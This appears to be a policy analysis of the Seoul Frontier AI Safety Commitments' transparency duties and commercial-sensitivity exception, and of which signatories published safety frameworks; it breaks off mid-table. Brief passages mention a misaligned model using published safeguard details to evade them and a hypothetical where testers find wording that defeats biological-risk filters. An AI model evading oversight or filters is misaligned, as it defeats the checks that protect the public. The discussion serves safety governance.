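# Transparency duties and the commercial-sensitivity exception in the Seoul AI safety commitments

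## What the Seoul signatories promised to disclose

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a short set of voluntary promises about how AI companies will handle severe risks from their most capable models and what they will tell outsiders. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted as a follow-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory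 news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, which brings the total to twenty.

The companies promised public transparency except where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. Judging how far this exception explains what the public never learned requires first establishing what the companies promised to disclose.

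The signatories called the commitments voluntary and named no inspector, penalty or court to enforce them. Governments did little to strengthen them. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration the same day. In it they "welcome" a joint statement on safety science but only "note" the companies' promises, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, praised the deal but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. A reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

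In a written answer in January 2025, a new British government promised binding rules that would build on the Seoul commitments (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but it has not delivered them. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers want an international agreement before any domestic law. The EU and California now have laws that refer to safety frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explained in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but those laws apply to companies whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments.

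### What the terms cover

Every duty in the text concerns "frontier AI" only. AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines this as very capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities equal or surpass those of "the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model that met it in May 2024 would fall well short now. A company whose best model trails its rivals' can also argue that it has nothing to report on, and the signatories appointed nobody to settle such arguments.

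The definition does not depend on release, though, so a model that only the company's staff can use still fits it. The duty to assess risk also applies "across the AI lifecycle". An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, expressed regret that the commitments contain nothing on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models in-house. No clause mentions this by name, but these provisions perhaps make the gap smaller than the commentary suggested.

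The commitments define a home government as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". That is the United States for eleven of the twenty signatories and China for three. Britain co-hosted the summit and runs a testing body, the AI Security Institute, but it is home government to none of them (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is Californian). A signatory that shares information with the institute is therefore sharing it with some other kind of "trusted actor", a term the text does not define.

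A threshold is the point at which a company says a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies may define their thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A footnote says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do this. The commitments also don't define "severe". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave examples of severe risks in a separate statement: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight.

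The signatories also left "safety framework" undefined, except that it must focus on severe risks. Stelling and colleagues describe such frameworks as company policies on how to identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, adds in its *Issue Brief* that a framework specifies the thresholds, tests and mitigations before the company develops the model. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

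A framework is a plan, while a model card, which some companies call a system card, is closer to a report on a particular model. It covers the model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests the company ran. The Seoul text never uses the term "model card", so any claim that a company broke its promise by releasing a model without one must rest on another duty in the document.

### Duties in the preamble

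Only one disclosure duty in the document has a calendar deadline. The companies undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The framework is meant "to demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, which a plan for the future can hardly do. In the British press release, each company is to publish a framework on how it *will* measure risks, and companies and researchers have generally treated the duty this way since. The four late joiners signed on the Friday before the summit's Monday opening and were given no later deadline, so on a literal reading they had only the weekend to publish. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

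The signatories also made a fairly firm promise to explain changes. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, and said that when they do they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". The reasons are useful because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, without change logs and justifications outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has sensibly adapted its framework or weakened it. However, a company could publish its reasons a year after a change and still comply with the wording.

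The preamble then lists eight "current best practices", which the companies "affirm their commitment to implement". Two of them concern disclosure. One is "to work toward information sharing", with no recipient or subject matter specified, so a company could comply without ever sharing anything. The other is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is the nearest the text comes to a model card. Seven of the sixteen companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publicly report the same three things, in voluntary commitments that *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises. The promise covers what a model can do and where people should use it, but not necessarily how close the model came to a threshold or what the safety tests found.

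### Duties in the numbered commitments

The eight numbered commitments fall under three outcomes. The list under each outcome opens with "They will", which applies to the first sentence of each commitment. Later sentences often use the weaker "should", and these contain most of what concerns outsiders.

Under Commitment I, companies will assess the risks of their models, including before deployment. They "should also consider" the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", whether these come from independent evaluators, home governments or other bodies that governments choose. Considering these results does not itself require a company to disclose anything. None of the companies promised outside evaluators the model access they need to produce results.

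Under commitment II, a company will set out its thresholds and check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close. It should take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The explanation, which is a "should" rather than a "will", may be the most valuable item on the list for outside readers, because a threshold is hard to criticise if the company gives no reasons for it.

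Commitments III and IV use stronger verbs. Companies will articulate how they will choose and apply mitigations, and will set out what they intend to do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it. Neither commitment specifies an audience, but this material belongs naturally in the safety framework, so it seems fair to read the February 2025 deadline as covering it. Commitment V, on investing in better methods, and Commitment VI, on adhering to I to V, are mostly internal (the early commentary on the text marked both "too meta to evaluate").

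Commitment VII sets the general duty, which is to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", subject to the exception. If the companies cannot publish more detailed information, they should still share it with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

How much the companies must disclose publicly depends on what "implementation" means. On a narrow reading, a web page describing the company's risk process in general terms is enough. On a broader reading, the company must report, for each frontier model, which risks it assessed, what it found, and whether the model was near a threshold. The broader reading seems better supported, because Commitments I and II are about particular models and so are carried out model by model, and because a general description of process would seldom contain anything sensitive enough to need an exception.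 But the text does not rule out the narrow reading, and a company that prefers it can point out that the text doesn't list what to report.

In Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks, and whether they keep to those frameworks. A company that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so, but saying nothing is a breach. Such an admission would still be useful, because customers and legislators would learn that no outsider checks the company's adherence.

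| Where | What the company owes | Recipient | Deadline | Verb and qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a safety framework | Public | French summit, February 2025 | "undertake" |
| Preamble | Explain changes of approach, with reasons | Public | None | "will" |
| Preamble | Share information | Not stated | None | "work toward" |
| Preamble | Report capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | Public | None | "affirm their commitment to implement" |
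| I | Consider outside evaluations | None (the company receives) | None of its own; risk assessment must start before deployment | "should", "as appropriate" |
| II | Explain how it chose its thresholds, with examples | Not stated | Alongside the thresholds | "should" |
| III, IV | Describe mitigations and what happens at a threshold | Not stated | None of its own; in practice, the framework's | "will" |
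| VII | Be transparent about carrying out I to VI | Public | None | "will", subject to the exception |
| VII | Share details it cannot publish | Trusted actors, including the home government or its appointed body | None | "should", "as appropriate" |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging risk, framework and adherence | Not stated; the outcome's heading mentions "external actors, including governments" | None | "will", "if at all" |

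### What the text leaves out

The largest omission is a deadline for reporting on each model. Commitment I ties the risk assessment to deployment, but no commitment sets a date for publishing the results. A company can test a model in March, release it in April and describe the tests in August, when millions of people may already have been using it for months.

The Seoul commitments set no standard reporting format either. One company may describe its risk assessment in a few lines and another in two hundred pages, with different tests and units, and both count as public transparency. By contrast, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a separate voluntary code, has a common reporting tool. The OECD launched it on the day the four late signatories joined the Seoul commitments, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all backed it, MLex reported.

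Officials knew that much remained open. Six months after the summit, the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held an invitation-only conference near San Francisco for about 100 people. The call for submissions, in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), included questions about what information companies should share publicly, with select groups, and only with governments. A reader might have expected commitment VII to answer these questions. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) presented the conference as a forum for exchanging ideas, and the conference did not check anyone's compliance.

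A researcher who thinks a signatory has withheld too much, or has published nothing, can write a blog post or a letter to the company, but no office receives complaints or rules on them. This leaves even basic facts uncertain. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and proposes outside reviews to find out. The British government keeps the official list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where the only update shown since publication is the addition of new names. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an MP asked in July 2025 what ministers were doing to ensure that signatories honour their promises. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected them "to stand by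 their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, but she mentioned no consequence for a company that broke its promises.

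## What the exception lets a company withhold

Commitment VII promises public transparency except where disclosure would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". Computer Weekly's report on the summit singled out this wording as a limit on the promise, but the limit is narrower than it first appears.

The exception opens with "except insofar as", which lets a company withhold only the information that meets the exception's conditions. If five pages of a hundred-page test report would help someone poison people, the company may hold back those five pages but still owes the public the other ninety-five. The exception also requires that disclosure "would" do harm, which is a stronger condition than "might". Disclosure is the default, so the company needs a reason to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum reversed this default in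 its advice on reporting biological tests, where it advised companies to share information more widely only when they have high confidence that no hazard will follow.

### The two grounds and the weighing test

The exception uses the word "risk" without qualification, whereas a safety framework need only deal with "severe risks", so the risk ground presumably extends to lesser harms such as ordinary fraud. It does not seem to cover a company's own risk of being sued or losing customers, though a company might argue that it does. Elsewhere in the commitments the risks are those that models pose, and the drafters would hardly have needed a separate ground for commercial information if "risk" included business risk.

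The signatories did not define "sensitive commercial information" either, and the phrase is broader than "trade secret". The verb "divulge" narrows it a little, since nobody can divulge what rivals already know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a developer loses little or no advantage by publishing what competitors know. It is less clear whether a bad test result counts. A finding that a model helps novices make a toxin could lose the company customers, so it is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes rules for outside reviews of AI companies, would let a developer request redactions of sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluators. It compares this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a company could not redact findings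 merely because they are unfavourable, a rule the Seoul text does not include.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Grammatically, it can qualify both "increase risk" and "divulge", or only "divulge". If it qualifies both, a company has to weigh everything it withholds against the benefit to society. If it qualifies only "divulge", any increase in risk justifies withholding information, however small the increase and however useful the information. The difference matters because almost any honest statement about a dangerous ability adds a little risk by revealing that the ability exists.

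The lack of a comma before "to a degree" slightly favours applying the test only to commercial information. The sense favours applying it to increased risk as well, because "increase to a degree" is more natural than "divulge to a degree". The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had already weighed risk against benefit in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023). That paper advises companies to redact details that expose a model's vulnerabilities or spread dangerous capabilities, unless publishing them would sufficiently help reduce the model's risks. The same passage advises companies to redact commercially sensitive details without any such weighing. The Seoul text is stricter on this point, because on either reading a company must weigh its commercial secrets against the public benefit.

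Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, applied commitment VII to a list of possible disclosures. He explains the weighing test only for commercial information. Where full publication could increase risk, he would send the full details to trusted actors and publish a limited version. Even under that approach, a company ought to ask whether publication raises risk overall. If publishing a flaw lets thousands of defenders protect themselves, risk may well fall, in which case the risk ground for withholding it doesn't apply.

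The companies' own versions of the exception are looser. According to extracts METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI may redact or summarise its results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Microsoft promises to take care to minimise information hazards (facts that are dangerous to spread) and to protect commercially sensitive information. In its framework at the time, Anthropic promised key information without "sensitive details". None of these passages mentions the benefit to society, the only part of the exception that favours the public.

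Under the commitments, companies that withhold information from the public "should still share" the more detailed version with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, presents this as the caveat to the exception. The caveat is weak because the verb is only "should", and "as appropriate" leaves the company to decide what to share, when and with whom. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on firm commitments to share specified information with peers and governments. G42 and Anthropic scored 90%, but seven companies scored 25% or less.

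The words "more detailed" may matter more to the public than the sharing duty itself, because they imply that a less detailed version is already public. A company that briefs its government but publishes nothing has therefore not done what the sentence describes.

### Where the exception applies

The exception applies only to the duty in commitment VII. The preamble's duties to publish a safety framework, explain changes to it, and report a model's capabilities and limitations have no exception of their own, and neither does the duty in commitment VIII to describe outside involvement. Taken literally, the commitments don't let a company cite commercial sensitivity as a reason for having no framework, dropping a threshold without explanation, or refusing to say whether outsiders check its work.

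The exception can plausibly apply to details inside a framework, although it doesn't excuse a company from publishing one. A framework contains the thresholds and mitigations that commitments II to IV require, and commitment VII covers how companies carry out those commitments.

A company's lawyer would answer that confidentiality applies throughout the document and that nobody needed to repeat it. A fair amount supports this. In the heading above commitments VII and VIII in AGORA's copy, companies promise to be "appropriately transparent", which qualifies both commitments. The preamble requires companies to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which plainly rules out total openness. It also treats the reporting of capabilities as a current best practice, and the practices the UK government described in 2023 included redaction. And nobody in Seoul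 can have meant that a company listing its model's limitations should publish a working method for getting round the safeguards.

When one clause contains an exception and the next does not, lawyers often infer that the drafters intended none in the next, but they developed that inference for statutes and contracts, and the Seoul commitments are neither. Commercial sensitivity probably does justify withholding details, but not complete silence. A company may have good reason to redact a paragraph of its framework, but it is hard to see what harm would come from the public knowing that the framework exists or that the company has changed a threshold. The case for withholding information is even weaker under commitment VIII. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to regard the identity of their outside evaluators as commercially sensitive, because they publish it after training anyway.

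### What a company need not do

A company decides for itself whether the exception applies. It does not have to tell readers that it has withheld something or why, and it never has to revisit the decision. The Seoul text provides for no independent oversight of these decisions, although in 2023 the UK government had suggested that a panel of independent experts could oversee companies' policies on what to share, to make sure their decisions were justifiable.

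The most harmful flaw in the exception is probably that companies have no duty to mark what they omit. If one company runs a test and withholds the result, and another never runs the test, their model cards look the same. Readers cannot dispute an omission they don't know about, so even a right of appeal would help them little. Nor can anyone count how often companies have relied on the exception.

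*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes publication rules for safety research, warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity" without a procedure for applying it. Under its rules, at least three people would decide whether to withhold information: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the field. They would sign an entry in a public log and set a date to review the restriction. Outsiders could challenge the restriction, its extension past that date, or the committee's independence. For research inside companies, the company's own safety team could replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary.

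That process is elaborate for one paragraph of a model card, but simpler ones exist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if its report confirms that it gave them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about them. Anthropic now promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to justify each one briefly, so a company can evidently write such a duty into its own policy.

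### Arguments about the risk ground

The simplest argument for withholding hazardous details is hard to reject. A report explaining how testers got weapons advice from a model would also show others how to get it. A full account of a company's computer security would show attackers the gaps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use published details of its safeguards to evade them. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where just hearing that AI could help with a biological attack may give someone the idea.

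According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers can publish general statements about risk without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. Withholding information also carries a safety risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) observes that several developers already share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But the science of testing is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure, so fuller public reports would let more experts suggest improvements. Secrecy makes it harder to discover when a flawed test has wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

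A more awkward problem, which the Frontier Model Forum partly acknowledges, is that individually reasonable decisions about what to publish mean the public learns most about the safest models and least about the most dangerous ones. The hazard of publishing a test report depends on what the test found. When a model turns out to lack a dangerous ability, the details are mostly harmless, and some experts want companies to publish more of them so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

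### Arguments about the commercial ground

Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company divides its computing power, or of which models belong to the same family, can reveal its research strategy and even a new training run long before the model is released. Keeping such details secret protects profits, and in some cases it may also slow a race between companies. If a company announced that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

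A company may also have agreed by contract to keep a supplier's or data owner's information confidential. The exception doesn't mention contracts, but much of what they protect would count as sensitive commercial information. Allowing some secrecy can also lead to more scrutiny overall. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that the right to request redactions could make companies more willing to let reviewers in.

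The commercial ground for withholding information is weak because the company weighs its own losses against a benefit that goes mostly to other people, and nobody else sees how it does this. Even a manager acting in good faith will tend to judge the company's loss larger than the public's gain if they know the loss exactly and have only a vague idea of the gain.

Companies may also withhold information in bad faith. Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that private parties increasingly use trade secret law for "open-ended concealment", well beyond its purpose of stopping competitors from misappropriating property. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. These cases show that a company with a product to sell can hide or distort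 the safety data it holds, though they don't show that AI companies do so.

AI companies also show hints of mixed motives. They often say that their training data is commercially sensitive, and exclusive data can be a real advantage, but Belfield notes an allegation that openness would also expose copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies may be reluctant to reveal how much their models do without human oversight, because this could attract regulators or bad publicity. That worry is about reputation, since the information would not teach rivals a technique.

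In most cases a company can publish a less sensitive version. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised or summary figures in place of exact computing budgets, short delays before naming a model's family, and confidential reports to third parties or regulators for the rest. According to the California report, there is also little risk in giving commercial secrets to a government that can keep them secure. Under the words "except insofar as", a company must publish a harmless summary if one exists.

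### An illustration: one biological-risk test

The company and figures in this example are invented. A signatory tests a new model with 100 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The model answers 70 correctly, while expert virologists answer 55. This result puts the model over the biological risk threshold in the company's framework, so the company adds filters to block dangerous requests. Testers then find a way of wording requests that gets past the filters about one time in five. The company trained the model on laboratory records licensed from a biotechnology firm, which it believes is why the model is so strong at virology.

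The company should publish the headline result, including the fact that the model crossed the threshold. Doing so might attract a few malicious users and frighten off some customers, but the public benefit is large because the score is the main evidence on whether the company is keeping commitment II. The Frontier Model Forum generally recommends publishing both high-level findings and human baselines. The scope of the weighing test matters more here than anywhere else in the example, because the company could withhold even the score if any increase in risk were enough.

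Most of the test method can be public too. Publishing the number of questions, the grading method and the virologists' qualifications poses little danger. A sample question helps readers judge how hard the test was, and McCaslin and colleagues show how to publish one safely. In their example, they remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, give the approximate length of the longer deletions and say how difficult the question is compared with the rest. The company can reasonably share the full set of questions only with trusted actors, since some may contain hazardous knowledge and a purpose-built test can be valuable property.

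According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts want companies to publish the methods that testers use to get the best performance out of a model, but there wasn't enough agreement for the Forum to recommend this. It suggests that companies could instead publish general principles or the number of hours testers spent.

The wording that defeats the filters is the clearest case for withholding. Publishing it would immediately help people misuse the model, and few people need it except those repairing the filters. The company could still report that its testers beat the filters one time in five, and say whether it has fixed the problem. The Forum is more cautious and would keep findings that point to an exploitable weakness out of public reports until the company has fixed it. It would allow wider sharing of the specifics after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. The exception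 sets no such time limit. Once the wording no longer works on any model, publishing it doesn't increase risk and the duty to disclose applies again, but the company has no obligation to check whether it still works.

Both grounds apply to the training details. A rival could license the same records, the biotechnology firm may have insisted on confidentiality, and a malicious developer would learn how to make a model better at virology. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold specific training data even from its trusted expert networks. A one-line statement that the training data included specialist virology records would reveal much less and help readers understand the score. The Forum notes that developers may wish to announce that they excluded such data. A company has less reason to disclose that it included the data, although that would matter more to outsiders.

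### Before and during training

Commitment I also calls for risk assessment, "as appropriate, before and during training". Disclosure at that stage would give outsiders more warning but would expose newer commercial secrets. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in January 2025 that early notice would let evaluators plan their work and give governments time to prepare cyber defences, schools and retraining services. He also considers the objection that disclosure is burdensome, and replies that companies already hold all the information on his eight-item list. Commitment VII does not list burden as a ground for withholding information.

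| What a company could disclose | What outsiders gain | Why the company might object | Belfield's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end of training | Time to prepare tests and public services | Rivals learn its release plans | Weigh cost against benefit |
| Expected computing power | A sign of the model's abilities, and of whether legal thresholds apply | Rivals can estimate performance and cost | Weigh |
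| Description of training data | Clues to biological abilities and to protection against tampering | Exclusive data is an advantage | Weigh |
| Expected capabilities and closeness to thresholds | Warning of new risks | Rivals learn about performance | Weigh |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Assurance that the company would notice surprises | May expose cyber weaknesses | Share, but choose the details carefully |
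| Location, owner, energy source and size of computing clusters | Assurance that there are no secret training runs; estimates of emissions | Reveals costs; may help attackers | Weigh; full details only to trusted actors if publication would increase risk |
| Security measures | Assurance against theft and sabotage | Shows attackers the gaps | Publicly confirm that security is sufficient; give trusted actors the details |
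| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | A way to judge how rigorous the tests will be | Little reason to object | Unlikely to be sensitive |

For five of the eight items, Belfield concludes that the company must weigh costs against benefits, but he doesn't say which should prevail. This is a fair account of what commitment VII requires. It also shows that a sympathetic expert can apply the test to each item and still not know what a company should publish.

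A company that weighs each item separately can also underestimate the benefit of disclosing it, because withholding one makes the others less useful. Belfield notes that outsiders could compare the length of training, the computing power and the size of the dataset with the company's forecast of the model's abilities. A mismatch would give them reason to ask questions.

Some commercial objections to disclosure apply only for a short time. A rival can gain a good deal from knowing a planned release date in advance, but almost nothing once the model is out. A company that couldn't publish its training dates and risk forecast beforehand without commercial harm could therefore publish them on release day, and readers could then check how well it had predicted its model's risks.

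## Safety frameworks published, missing and changed

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, because readers can look for the document on a company's website. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul met the February 2025 deadline by publishing a framework before or during the French summit. The other six still had none in September 2026.

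### Who published, and when

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the signatories' frameworks and dated each one.

| First version | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) | |
| June and July 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| 3 to 9 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | |
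| During the French summit, 10 and 11 February 2025 | xAI (a draft), Cohere | |
| 17 February 2025 | | Nvidia |
| None by September 2026 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Three of these companies had a framework before the Seoul summit, so the commitments did not prompt theirs. The deadline does seem to have prompted others. Six frameworks came out between 3 and 11 February 2025, and it is hard to think of another reason for the rush. xAI's was only a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (2025). The final version appeared on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

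No company has joined the list since Nvidia. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu counted the same twelve nine months later. Of the eight remaining signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published no framework. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out of its count. That seems fair, since the companies had promised a document about severe risks from frontier models, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be a frontier model.

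The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced grades for the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded each company on whether it had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and on how good its policy was, judged mostly by its text. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had left at least one component unfulfilled. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks the tracker's results down into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

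Six original signatories had no framework, which matches the number of F grades, so those grades probably mark missing documents rather than bad ones. The ten include Meta, which had published a week before the deadline, so the Midas Project clearly required more than publishing a framework. It also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades are one small group's opinion, and the difference between a B- and a C matters little. The number of companies that published nothing is a more reliable finding because anyone can check it.

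### Whether the exception could excuse a missing framework

Neither METR's index nor the Midas Project's announcement records any company citing commercial sensitivity or safety as its reason for having no framework. That argument would have been weak, because the exception covers at most the sensitive details in a framework. It would have been weaker still because twelve other companies did publish frameworks. Among them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic presumably have more valuable secrets than most of the eight companies without one, yet they described their thresholds and safeguards without revealing those secrets.

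Other excuses are more plausible. A company could say that none of its models counts as frontier AI, which may well be true of some of the eight. But Cohere and Naver don't lead the field either, and they published. Such a company could also write a single page explaining why its models fall below the frontier and what would change that assessment. MiniMax and 01.AI can add that they signed only three days before the deadline, which was a reasonable excuse in February 2025 but a weak one by September 2026.

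Mistral has come closest to a public defence, though not of its record on the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it last of nine companies and gave it an F for safety frameworks. When the news agency AFP asked for comment, Mistral replied that the index wasn't suited to its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. This would be a weak argument about the Seoul promise, because the signatories wrote no exemption for open models, and Meta published a framework while it too was releasing models for download. A developer that can't recall a model after release arguably has more need to explain beforehand how it will judge the risks.

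### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks but none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, although commitment II requires thresholds of some kind. Eight companies set conditions for halting a model's development. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere left out nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considers research on them still too immature, so it is debatable whether its framework focuses on "severe risks" as the ministers in Seoul meant the term.

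Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined the twelve documents much more closely, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary way, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may".

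Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies scored lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, where ten of the twelve got less than 22%.

Stelling and colleagues mainly complain that outsiders often can't tell from these documents whether a company has kept its word. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate", so a company that carries on regardless has broken no promise. They also promise to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the term, so no test result could prove that a company had gone too far. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms that someone else could check.

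Many companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now, so outsiders have nothing to assess until the danger has arrived. Several also measure their risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, although under commitment II they should explain how they chose them.

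The pattern of scores is evidence against confidentiality being the main cause of this vagueness, though it might explain some of it. Companies have especially good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights, since the details would help thieves, yet the frameworks are most precise on this subject. Combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion gives 74% for these security measures but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from other industries, while deployment safety has no such tradition. They also calculate that a company which adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Because competitors have already published these commitments, it would be difficult for a company to claim that they are too sensitive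 to publish.

Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural, because AI risk management is a young field and they deliberately compared it with industries that have had decades to learn. They assessed only the frameworks, so the scores can understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. xAI got 75% for its commitments to disclose risk assessments, one of the highest scores on that criterion, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The scoring also required judgement. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's text was more explicit. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

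None of this weakens the finding about vagueness much, because Stelling and colleagues quote the passages they mark down, so readers can judge the wording for themselves. Whether vagueness is a fault depends on what a framework is for. If it guides a company's own staff, room to adapt is useful, and rigid rules written too early could do harm. But the Seoul signatories promised frameworks to demonstrate how they had achieved responsible development, and a framework compatible with almost any conduct does little to demonstrate that.

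### How fully companies explain their changes

Companies may revise their frameworks, but under the preamble they have to tell the public and give their reasons. Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it, such as a change log or a blog post. Zhu compared the old and new texts one commitment at a time and listed every material change. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who is responsible, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. For each one, Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

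| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Identified | Only the general area mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
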